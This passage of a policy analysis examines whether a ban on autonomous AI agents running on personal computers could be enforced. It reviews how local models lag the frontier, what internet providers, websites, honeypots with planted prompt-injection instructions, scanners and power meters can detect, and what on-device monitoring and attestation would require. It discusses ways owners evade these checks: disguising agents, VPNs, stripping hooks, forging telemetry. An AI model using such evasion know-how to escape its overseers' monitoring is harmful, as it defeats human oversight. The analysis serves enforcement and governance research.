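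The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on it in December 2024, and the South Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025. The lag was 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

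Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The measure based on people's votes shows the longest lag, which is consistent with this, but one measure is weak evidence. The four measures also overlap, since the Artificial Analysis index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. None of them mainly tests long series of actions, which matter most for an autonomy ban. Some of Epoch's assumptions overstate the lag. For example, it left out models that exceed the card's memory, though users can run some of them by keeping part of the weights in ordinary memory and accepting a lower speed.

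In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI (2025) concluded that any frontier AI capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which complicates regulators' options. It also described models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which is an exaggeration if it means models that need a $2,500 graphics card.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have updated the estimate for gaming cards. *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject, included no newer edition in late November 2026. Its 2026 studies cover open-weight models of all sizes, including those that need a data centre. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5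 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model on each day and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the frontier model's, the lag grew to six months. They add that companies don't always publish their most capable models, so the true gap is probably larger.

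Other comparisons also give longer lags. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind at cyber tasks, and in September it found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may be because some companies host open models badly, which would lower those models' scores on private tests.

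If the same factor applied to gaming cards, Epoch's 6 to 12 months would become one to two years. This is only a rough estimate, because the studies used different models and tests. But for a ban meant to last, it makes little difference whether an ability reaches home computers after eight months or twenty.

### How many capable devices are there?

The best available count is in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, where Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues propose using idle chips in personal devices to relieve US data centres. They estimate that the United States has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with hardware suited to AI. That includes about 40 million Macs with Apple's own chips, 20 to 25 million machines with Nvidia RTX graphics, and 10 to 15 million other recent PCs with an AI processor. The estimate covers computers in homes, offices and schools, but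 not phones, tablets or games consoles.

Dunnmon and colleagues estimate the combined capacity of 70 million personal computers by assuming that each performs 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The total is about 10.5 billion trillion operations a second. They compare this with 14 million H100-class chips in American data centres, which at 2,000 trillion operations a second each total 28 billion trillion. On these figures, the personal computers have 30 to 40% as much capacity as the data centres, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s.

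The authors acknowledge that these are order-of-magnitude figures. The average also covers machines of very different speeds. Apple rates the AI processor in its M4 chip at 38 trillion operations a second, so the gaming machines presumably supply most of the total. More importantly, the count ignores memory. A Mac with 8 gigabytes counts as much as one with 128, though it can't hold a 27B model, and many gaming laptops have only 6 or 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Far fewer than 70 million machines can therefore run the strongest local models. Even one in twenty would be 3.5 million computers in one country, compared with the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

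Owners of the other machines can use smaller models. Dunnmon and colleagues cite a study in which models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of real chat and reasoning queries, but each query needed only one answer. If an agent had the same success rate at every step and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a 20-step task only 9% of the time. Real agents can often recover, and many steps are easy, so this calculation only illustrates why good chat results don't guarantee a good agent.

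### Further spread

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* predicts an index score of about 75 by May 2027 on the same 128-gigabyte laptop. The forecast depends on scores continuing to double every 10.7 months, developers continuing to find better designs, and Artificial Analysis keeping its scale unchanged. The arithmetic is wrong, because a score of 47 that doubled every 10.7 months would reach 102 after a year, above the scale's maximum of 100. If the score instead kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would reach about 66. Scores are clearly rising, but the article gives no good reason to expect 75 in particular.

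Osman's forecast is easier to test. According to AI Engineer (2026), he expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the large open-weight models of 2026, by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. His forecast assumes that developers will build a much smaller model with the same abilities and release its weights. He calls the estimate conservative, and Epoch's figures support him. If the models that run on gaming cards are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and the best open-weight models are 4 months behind, the gap between them is only 2 to 8 months. If benchmark tuning hides half of the true gap, it would be 4 to 16 months, still less than 18.

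A longer lag might not offer much protection anyway. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, an essay named after one of Anthropic's most capable models, argues that more and more tasks will reach a point where a smarter model barely improves the result. Sorting newsletters from meeting invitations is probably close to that point already. For such tasks, a ban would have to deal with the models already on people's computers.

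## What can be detected from outside the device?

Someone who runs an illegal agent on a downloaded model doesn't need a supplier whose records could expose her. Outsiders can still observe what enters and leaves her home, mainly internet traffic and electricity. To enforce the ban from those traces, the authorities would have to show that an agent ran, whose it was, and that nobody approved its actions. Website operators can often recognise an agent that uses their sites, but they can rarely tell whether a person approved what it did.

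### Traces of four kinds of agent

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, compared what outsiders can observe of agents in four kinds of deployment. Their study, for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, draws on published research and 14 expert interviews. It is about finding AI systems that have escaped human control, but an agent that somebody runs illegally would leave much the same traces:

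- A company may run an agent for its own staff in a cloud environment. The company and the model provider have detailed logs, but outsiders learn something only after a mistake, such as a control panel left open to the internet.
- A software vendor may build an agent into a product that it sells to many companies. The vendor has the logs, and outsiders can do little more than assess its security and any list of components it publishes.
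- A hybrid agent's calls to its model provider are in principle visible on the network.
- A fully local agent makes no such calls, and the traces visible from outside are "close to zero".

Only hybrid and fully local agents normally run on personal devices. For hybrid agents, the study describes traffic to model providers as the most reliable detection point available, because only a few companies can host frontier models and any agent that depends on one has to contact them. That description comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, and the infrastructure chapter is based on four of the 14 interviews. The study rates the feasibility of this detection method as medium.

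The claim also depends on how good local models are. One interviewee, a software engineer, said that models on hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart", and he expected rising memory prices to push users further towards the cloud. But the study came out in June 2026, before the release of Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a gaming card and came close to Claude Opus 4.6 in one of Alibaba's own tests. Higher prices also don't affect machines people already own. Watching the providers may be a good way to find an agent that needs the best model available, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban on agents that sort email, since their owners can switch to a local model as soon as the authorities start looking.

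### The internet provider

When a device opens a connection, its internet provider can always see the time and the amount of data transferred. The provider can usually also see the address of the server at the other end, and often the server's name, but it cannot read encrypted content.

A hybrid agent produces a fairly distinctive record. The device contacts the model provider every few seconds while the loop runs, and the uploads tend to grow because each one normally includes the whole exchange so far. An OpenClaw assistant with its default heartbeat would also contact the provider every thirty minutes through the night.

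Such a record might justify a closer look, but it doesn't prove much. A programmer who approves every change to her code produces similar traffic with longer pauses. Bollinger and colleagues concede that so many developers now use these services that volume alone is not a reliable signal, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. One of their interviewees, who had worked on security detection, described years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". The user can also send her traffic through a VPN (a service that relays it in encrypted form), so the internet provider sees only the VPN's address. The model provider's logs would be much better evidence, but they exist only for hybrid agents.

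With a fully local agent, the internet provider sees only the agent's connections to outside servers, even if the model runs on a desktop in the next room. The inbox agent connects to the mail company, as an ordinary mail program does every few minutes. The software engineer in the Arcadia Impact study pointed out that a local agent has the same hardware, browser and network connection as the machine's owner, and leaves the same traces.

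### Websites

Website operators can observe much more, because a page can include a script that records how a visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls. In 2026 several research groups tested whether such records can be used to distinguish agents from people.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They had seven commercial and open-source agents do these tasks, 1,000 times each, and asked 56 students to do them too. The agents used the pointer and keyboard very differently from the students. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the screen. Some agents pasted whole sentences, and others typed with gaps of a few thousandths of a second between keys.

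The researchers trained a classifier on these records to tell the seven agents and the students apart. Using behaviour alone, it had an F1 score of 0.9994, where 1 means that it found every member of each group and put no one in the wrong group. When they added technical details of the browser, such as fonts and screen size, it made no mistakes. Its accuracy levelled off after about a minute of browsing.

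A classifier that gets a perfect score on a small test could still wrongly flag many people as agents. The researchers had 546 sessions by students and kept a fifth of all their data for testing, so the test included only about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier got all of those right, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%, with 95% confidence. On a website with a million human visits a day, that would be up to 27,000 visits wrongly flagged daily. Each student also did every task three times, so the classifier had probably been trained on other sessions by most of the students in the test.

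The classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and was between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser details added. The classifier could choose only among the students and the seven agents it was trained on, so these scores don't show how it would handle an eighth agent.

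Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that the categories a detector uses matter as much as its data. Existing detectors sort visitors into humans and bots (simple automated programs). The researchers trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of them each classed 30 to 39% of the agent sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors found every agent session in all 30 runs. The neural network version misclassified about 1.5% of human sessions as "bot" and none as "agent".

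The researchers also tried to disguise the agent. In the most elaborate attempt, it replayed mouse movements recorded from real people, but the detector still caught all 524 sessions. A physical mouse sends a continuous stream of small signals as it moves and scrolls, which Playwright, the program operating the browser, doesn't reproduce. The detector was therefore recognising Playwright and would have missed the same model behind different software.

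That is a serious weakness for enforcement, because the owner of a device can replace the software. Choudhary and colleagues left out agents that send their clicks through the operating system or through a small gadget that imitates a mouse, and expect that catching these would take other methods. Their human data also came from a different source than their agent data: recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). The result held up when they removed the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, but the two sets of recordings might still differ in ways unrelated to whether a person or an agent was in control.

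Disguise can backfire, though. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites protected by common defences, including CAPTCHAs and the free tools of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of all websites. Some agents got past every defence, but all six differed from human visitors in their network addresses, the way they set up encrypted connections, or the details of their browsers. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. The comparison with people was narrow, because the researchers used their own machines to represent normal traffic.

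Fingerprints of this kind also go out of date. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that Skyvern, an open-source agent, filled in forms without pressing any keys. Wang and colleagues found that it typed up to 20 characters of each entry with key presses and inserted the rest directly, possibly because the two teams tested different versions. Most agents now do little to pass as human. A ban would give users a reason to disguise them, and once one person had successfully disguised an open-source agent, the method would soon be available to everyone.

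Even a perfect detector of AI agents would not settle whether anyone had broken the law. The same program operated the same mailbox on Tuesday, when the user approved each deletion, and on Wednesday, when she was asleep. The website's record might show longer and less regular gaps between actions on Tuesday, while she read each request, but a slow model on a laptop also causes gaps. Activity at four in the morning is at best weak evidence that nobody approved it. If the agent connects to the mail server directly, as mail programs do, there are no pointer movements or keystrokes to analyse. The mail company knows more than any other outsider, because it can see the thirty deletions and six replies and identify the account's owner. But a mail filter could have made the deletions, and the owner could have scheduled the replies.

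People who receive replies from a local agent might notice something odd. According to Bollinger and colleagues, reports from people who deal with the agent may be the only outside record that it did anything. But someone has to recognise what happened and bother to report it, and nobody is obliged to investigate reports in the existing public databases of AI incidents.

### Signed identities

Agents could instead identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, a system that Cloudflare and other companies have begun to use, lets them do this with digital signatures. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. A valid signature is much harder to fake than a name in the request, because only someone who holds the secret key can produce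 it.

A missing signature doesn't distinguish an agent from a person, because people's browsers don't sign their requests and neither do many agents. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as examples of agents that don't sign. When they tested Cloudflare's free blocking tools, the tools stopped only one of the seven, Manus, from completing the tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the tools probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

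*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses three ways to make AI agents' activity visible: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring that flags or blocks suspicious behaviour, and activity logs for later investigation. All three are easiest when a company runs the agent for its users, because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through the company's systems. A person who runs an agent on her own hardware can leave out the identifier and delete the logs. Chan and colleagues point out that a malicious user might run an agent this way to avoid detection.

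They propose two substitutes for such cases. The first is that companies renting out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they have these measures in place, but that has no effect on a home PC. The second, more relevant proposal is that websites and other services turn away agents without an accepted identifier. A bank, for instance, could accept payments only from agents that a trusted company vouches for. An unidentified agent could still read files on the home PC but could not make payments through that bank.

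An agent could get round this by posing as a person, and the studies of browsing behaviour suggest that websites would not always detect this. Chan and colleagues accept that services might then have to demand proof that a customer is human, but they leave open how to do that without making everyone reveal their identity. They also worry that if useful services admit only agents from certified companies, users will have to rely on those companies, whatever data the companies collect. They suggest limiting the requirement to risky services and giving business use priority over personal use. That seems a sensible way to reduce harm, but it would leave most private agents, including the one in the inbox, outside the system.

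An identifier doesn't prove that a person approved the agent's actions either. It could include who runs the agent and which tools it can use, but any statement that a person approves every step would come from software the user controls. A bank can avoid relying on that software by asking the customer to confirm each payment herself. The bank then has its own evidence that she approved the payment, but not that she approved the steps leading up to it.

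### Decoy servers

Security researchers also use honeypots, which are servers that look vulnerable but exist only to record attacks. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted one to catch AI agents that break into computers. They planted instructions in the server's output for any language model reading it to run an unusual command. A simple attack program would ignore the instructions, and a person might follow them, but only after taking time to read them. In the researchers' trials, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that followed the instructions that quickly was therefore probably an agent.

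Researchers ran decoys at ten internet addresses for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, eight of which looked like the work of AI agents. Some of those eight are doubtful. In one case the visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was more likely a person.

The deployment dates from around the end of 2024, so the rate of one in a million is a poor guide to how many such agents exist now. The speed test may also fail for agents on home hardware. At 35 tokens a second, a response of 100 tokens takes almost three seconds, so a local agent could look like a fast human. The planted messages have become less reliable too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist instructions planted this way. It also cites a test in which an attacking agent recognised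 97% of open-source honeypots when given a list of telltale signs, and 19% without the list.

Honeypots are useful against agents that search the internet for weak servers, and these agents are among the most dangerous. An agent that only visits its owner's mailbox will never encounter a honeypot.

### The download site

The site that hosts a model's weights can record which file was downloaded, when, and from which internet address, along with the user's name if the site requires an account. The user's internet provider can see a large transfer from that site, though a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is a smaller download than many video games.

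Download records could help the authorities see which models are spreading. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansani, who found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories for models modified to weaken their safety training, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. The number of users may be lower or higher, because one person or automated system may download the same model many times and a single download can supply a whole office.

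A download record shows at most that someone once had a model, not whether she kept it or how she used it. The records also miss anyone who copied the file from a friend's drive or got it through a file-sharing network.

### Scans of public addresses

Some companies regularly send test messages to addresses across the whole internet to see which programs respond. This can reveal local models when their owners have left them open to outside connections. Ollama, a common program for running models at home, makes a model available to other software through a numbered channel called a port. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but users can change that setting, for instance to reach the model from their phone.

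In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, an internet-scanning company, reported finding about 175,000 different Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were on home internet connections. Nearly half were set up to let the model call tools, which an agent must be able to do. The total includes machines that appeared only briefly, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

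The scan shows that local models are widespread and that some people are careless with them. A server's response can include a list of the installed models, which is better evidence of possession than a download record. But the ability to call tools doesn't show that an agent is running, let alone running without approval. Strangers may also be using an open server without its owner's knowledge.

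The scan misses every installation that still has the default setting, and most of those behind a home router, which normally blocks uninvited connections. Nobody knows how many installations it misses, so the figure of 175,000 can't be used to estimate the total. If police began to use such scans, owners could avoid detection by restoring the default setting, and their agents would work as before.

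### The electricity company

Large data centres can be detected by their power use, but a single agent uses too little to stand out. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at up to 450 watts. A demanding game typically draws roughly 300 to 450 watts on this card, and a language model usually draws about the same or somewhat less, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for weights from memory. With the rest of the PC, an agent might use 400 watts, or 3.2 kilowatt-hours in eight hours. An electric car on a 7-kilowatt home charger uses that much in less than half an hour. A MacBook Pro, whose charger supplies at most 140 watts, would use at most about 1.1 kilowatt-hours in the same eight hours.

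Even if the law let the authorities read home meters freely, a meter that reports once every half hour would show only that something in the house had used a few hundred watts. A more detailed reading might show that a computer was busy all night, but it could have been rendering a video or running a game left on, and a supervised agent would use just as much power as an autonomous one.

China's ban on bitcoin mining shows how hard it is to find hidden computing even when it uses far more electricity. Miners earn new coins by running specialised machines that make huge numbers of guesses. A common model in 2021 drew about 3,250 watts around the clock, or 78 kilowatt-hours a day, about 24 times what the gaming PC uses overnight. Most miners also join a pool, which shares out work and rewards over the internet, so their machines must contact it regularly.

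The Chinese government began cracking down on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021 and banned it completely that September. It had large advantages over a government looking for local agents, including state-owned electricity companies and extensive control of the internet. In Jiangsu province, the communications regulator looked for traffic to mining pools and reported 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is about 58 kilowatt-hours per address, much more than a household PC uses.

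China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining drove out many of the largest operations. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of world mining was about two-thirds in early 2020 and fell to zero in July and August 2021, but by September it was back to about 22%. The centre's estimates are based on the internet addresses miners use to connect to their pools, so the most likely explanation is that some miners kept running over the summer and hid their location. In late 2025 the industry's Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14%.

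A hidden AI agent is much harder to detect than a hidden cryptocurrency mine. It uses a small fraction of the power, doesn't have to run all day, and, if fully local, has no equivalent of a mining pool to contact. A running model alone also doesn't prove an offence, as a running mining machine did where mining was banned.

### Agents that never leave the device

Most of these methods rely on the agent doing something online, but plenty of useful work requires no connection. An agent can sort ten years of photographs, reorganise a folder of tax records, or rewrite and test a program on a laptop with its wireless switched off. The internet provider then has no activity to record, the agent visits no websites that could monitor its behaviour, and scanners can't reach it. The only evidence left outside the device is a possible record of the original download and a slightly higher electricity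 bill. The operating system could record each file the agent opened, but reading those records requires access to the device.

Some agents fall in between. The inbox agent could download the mail and spend hours offline deciding what to do with it. Outsiders would see only the minute it then spends online deleting messages and sending replies.

| Observer | What it can observe | What that can prove | What it misses |
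|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Which servers a home contacts, when, and how much data passes | That someone there uses a hosted model | All calls to a local model; anything sent through a VPN |
| Website | Clicks, typing, browser details, account name | Often that an agent is operating the account | Whether a person approved each step; well-disguised agents |
| Decoy server | Commands from whoever attacks it, and their timing | That an attacker is probably an AI agent | Every agent that doesn't attack it |
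| Download site | File, time, internet address, sometimes a name | That someone obtained a model | Copies from elsewhere; all later use |
| Scanner of public addresses | Model servers that accept outside connections, and often their models | That a machine has a model ready to run | Servers with default settings or behind most home routers |
| Electricity company | Total power use over time | That something in the home used power | What the computer was doing, and for whom |

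## What would detection on the device require?

Even if an agent leaves almost no trace outside a device, the device itself holds plenty of evidence. The weights are on the drive, the processor works hard while the model runs, and every request and result passes through the controlling program. To use that evidence, a government would need endpoint monitoring, which is software or hardware on a device that records its activity and reports it to someone else. Companies already monitor staff machines, antivirus programs look for hidden cryptocurrency miners, and game publishers look for cheats. Each of these covers part of the problem, but a monitor for an autonomy ban would have to cover all of it, on machines whose owners may not want it there.

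### Enrolling devices and finding model files

A monitor can report only on devices that have it, so the authorities would first need a register of every device that can run an agent. For each device, they would record an identifier, the owner, the processor and the amount of memory. They would then install the monitor and keep checking that it was still installed.

A company can run this kind of detection because it owns the machines. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that companies could find OpenClaw on their Windows devices and block the common ways of running it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the search covers only devices that a company has already connected to Defender, Microsoft's security software.

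The register would show only that a device could hold a model, so the monitor would next search the drive for weights. It would read the name, size and format of each large file and compute a hash, a short code that is the same for identical files and almost certainly different for any others. A list of published models' hashes would identify exact copies, but it would never be complete because every quantised or modified version has a different hash. The monitor could also flag any file in a format used for models. That would catch unlisted models, but also the small ones that ordinary programs include for jobs such as removing background noise from calls.

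Company tools already take this kind of inventory. CrowdStrike's *Secure Shadow AI at the Control Plane with Falcon for IT* describes one that lists local models, agent frameworks and connections to outside services. Microsoft's Defender finds more than 20 types of agent and related software on Windows and macOS, including OpenClaw and Ollama, according to Shteinberg's *The next frontier in endpoint security* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Shadow AI Visibility Service* says one customer had counted 150 agents, but CrowdStrike found more than 500. That figure comes from a sales page and doesn't show how many agents CrowdStrike itself missed.

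Finding a model doesn't prove an offence, though, because the same file serves for permitted and banned use.

### Recognising inference from processor activity

To find out whether anyone was using the model, the monitor would have to read the processor's activity. Antivirus software already does this to find cryptojackers, programs that secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

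Intel's processors contain a unit that counts low-level events as instructions run. Cryptocurrency mining repeats the same mathematical operations, which produces an unusual pattern of counts. When the counts pass a threshold, a machine-learning model checks whether the pattern looks like mining. Microsoft says that disguising the miner's code makes no difference, because the signal comes from the work the processor does. The method also detects miners inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one.

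This telemetry is already widespread. Engineers Garage's *Intel and Microsoft collaborate to end cryptojacking* put the number of PCs capable of it at nearly a billion in 2021, and Microsoft turns the mining check on by default wherever its antivirus program is running. Microsoft's *Hardware based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) reported that the antivirus program was finding cryptojackers on hundreds of thousands of devices a month. That figure covers all the program's detection methods and doesn't show how many miners it missed.

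Tests with known miners give some idea of how often a detector would miss a program. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a study of Linux cloud servers, tried an earlier method that flags any program using more than 10% of the processor. At best it caught 81.2% of samples from one family of miners, because some miners don't use much of the processor. The study's own detector stayed at about 98% across the activity levels tested. So a good detector can catch nearly all programs of a known kind, at least when the tester chooses the samples.

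But mining is easier to detect than inference. In one campaign that Microsoft described, the miner ran inside Notepad, the Windows text editor. Notepad doesn't need a whole processor to edit text, and Defender combined the processor signal with evidence that another program had inserted code into Notepad. Someone who installs a model on purpose doesn't create anomalies like these.

Models also tend to run on the graphics processor, which Intel's counters don't cover. But graphics processors have readings of their own, such as power and temperature. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which a program without administrator rights used these two readings to identify a language model's family.

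Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside the chip instead. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded the signal in five-second stretches while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, which is about what a gaming PC can run, but all the recordings came from one chip. An inspector would also have to attach a probe to each machine, which is feasible in a few data centres but not in millions of homes.

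If a software monitor could do as well, it could detect when a device was running a language model, but the graphics card does the same kind of work whether or not a person approves the agent's actions. Pauses in that work would be as ambiguous on the device as they are when observed from a website.

### Recognising an agent loop

The monitor would therefore need to record what happens between bursts of inference: which programs start, which files they open, which commands they run and what they connect to. Company security software already collects much of this. CrowdStrike's sensor records the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on a machine. The difficulty is telling which of those records belong to an agent.

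Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why behaviour alone is not enough. They divide what an observer can record about a program into its behaviour, such as which other programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and its identity, meaning the names of the software, its publisher, and the services it contacts. Two programs with the same behaviour but different identities are behavioural twins, and an observer who records only behaviour cannot tell them apart.

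For example, an AI agent script might repeatedly contact a language model and run commands, while an ordinary automation script might contact an online software catalogue just as often and run the same commands. A detector that uses only behaviour has to give both the same label, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags the ordinary script.

The argument is conclusive when an agent and a script behave identically, but real agents and scripts rarely do. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a more sophisticated detector might notice that a model's output arrives token by token, or how soon a command follows it. They tested only two simple rules. The stricter one flags a script or similar program that has an encrypted outside connection and has started a command line, directly or through another program.

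They compared these rules with their own Agent Detector, which also uses a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 address entries for model services. The test covered 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, with five repetitions on one Windows PC. Both simple rules flagged every behavioural twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found each agent in most of its runs.

Agent Detector also uses little computing time. It takes a snapshot once an hour, and each scan lasts about 154 milliseconds. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching it, eight hourly scans would detect such an agent overnight 96% of the time. Agents that ran only briefly could finish between scans and go undetected.

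A fully local agent is harder for Agent Detector to identify, because the tool relies heavily on the names of outside model services, and a local agent contacts only another program on the same machine. Agent Detector recognises common programs for running local models, such as Ollama, but a home-made agent can be a few dozen lines of code with no product name or installer.

The inbox agent might also escape Agent Detector's rule for identifying a probable agent, which requires that a program both contact a model and start a command line. An agent that sorts mail only needs to send web requests to the mail company, which it can do without starting another program. A detector would then have to rely on other evidence, such as the agent's settings files.

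Canale and Soulis designed their detector for employees who aren't trying to hide anything. They exclude personal devices that no company manages. They also say that such a detector "cannot win against a determined local administrator", and the owner of a home PC is usually its administrator.

CrowdStrike says its commercial product, Falcon Guardian, finds previously unknown agents as well as known ones, but this is a vendor's claim rather than a measured detection rate. Spektion, another security vendor, makes a more modest claim in *Local inference is the blind spot in AI security tooling* (2026): software on the device can observe a program loading the weights, starting tools and reading files even when no data leaves the machine. That is probably right if the device's owner leaves the monitoring software alone.

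### Recording actions and approvals

Even a detector that found every agent loop would flag Tuesday as well as Wednesday. Files and processor load can't tell the two apart, so the monitor would need a record of what the model proposed, what the person approved and what the software then did. For one deletion, the two records might look like this:

| Event | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs a request to delete message 3 | 21:04:10 | 02:13:10 |
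| Program shows the request to the user | 21:04:11 | No record |
| User approves it | 21:04:19 | No record |
| Program deletes message 3 | 21:04:20 | 02:13:11 |

To comply with the ban, Wednesday's agent would have needed 36 approvals, one before each deletion or reply. The record would also have to identify those actions, so it would contain a good deal of the user's correspondence.

Some agents, like OpenClaw, have hooks that already make most of this data available. Microsoft's Defender uses hooks to read the user's prompt, each tool request before it runs, and each result, and scans them for malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. A government could use the same hooks to check for approvals. But in mid-2026 Defender offered this protection for only two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, with OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex due to follow. The method also works only if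 the agent has hooks and still uses them, and anyone can rewrite an open-source agent to remove them.

Shteinberg notes that Defender can also show whether an agent's "auto-approve" setting is on. That would help catch people who don't realise they are breaking the law. But the setting only shows how someone configured the agent, not whether they were reading and approving its actions at the time.

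A record that someone pressed the approval button is weak evidence that a person approved if another program could have pressed it. The device would need a way to confirm that a person was there, such as a fingerprint reader whose signal other software can't imitate. For the inbox, she would have to scan her fingerprint 36 times, and the scans still wouldn't prove that she had read what she was approving.

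### Proving that the monitor is intact

All of these records come from a machine the suspect controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge a chip's own readings or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that current graphics processors offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful owner can modify the processors. The authorities would therefore need evidence that the monitor was genuine and still running.

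Remote attestation is meant to provide it. A device sends a cryptographic proof of which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the hardware, where the owner is not supposed to be able to read it.
2. When the device starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, and the protected hardware stores the hashes.
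3. A server sends the device a random number, so that it can't reuse an old answer.
4. The protected hardware signs the random number and the hashes with its secret key. The server checks the signature, then compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

Phones are the most familiar example. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's developer check whether a phone runs a certified version of Android, and Apple offers a similar service for checking that an app is genuine. A bank can use the result to refuse service to a modified phone. These checks work fairly well because a few companies control the hardware and the operating system, but enthusiasts have repeatedly got modified phones past them.

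Attestation shows that approved software started, but not that the software is free of exploitable flaws. If the approved monitor fails to recognise a new agent, its report will be wrong even though the attestation is valid.

For PCs, the best evidence comes from online games. Some cheats aim the player's weapon automatically, so anti-cheat software has to find forbidden automation on a machine whose owner wants to hide it. Ordinary antivirus software has the owner's cooperation, but the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* explains that in cheating the owner is the attacker and helps the attack succeed.

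Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied 11 popular shooting games and found cheats on sale for all of them. They tested each game's defences with 14 experiments and ranked them by strength. They also followed the status pages of nine cheat-selling sites for 37 days to see how often the sellers listed their cheats as working. These are six of the games, from the strongest defence to the weakest:

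| Game | Where the anti-cheat software runs | Cheats followed | Average time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from the moment the PC starts | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 29 | 70% |
| Overwatch 2 | As an ordinary program | 10 | 74% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 15 | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | As an ordinary program | 11 | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the game's servers | 3 | 98% |

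The kernel is the core of the operating system, and software that runs there can inspect almost everything else on the machine. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) concludes that kernel defences are the most effective against many kinds of cheat because they have the same powers as a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in the system. But even Valorant, whose anti-cheat software runs in the kernel all the time, had at least one cheat that its seller listed as working throughout the 37 days.

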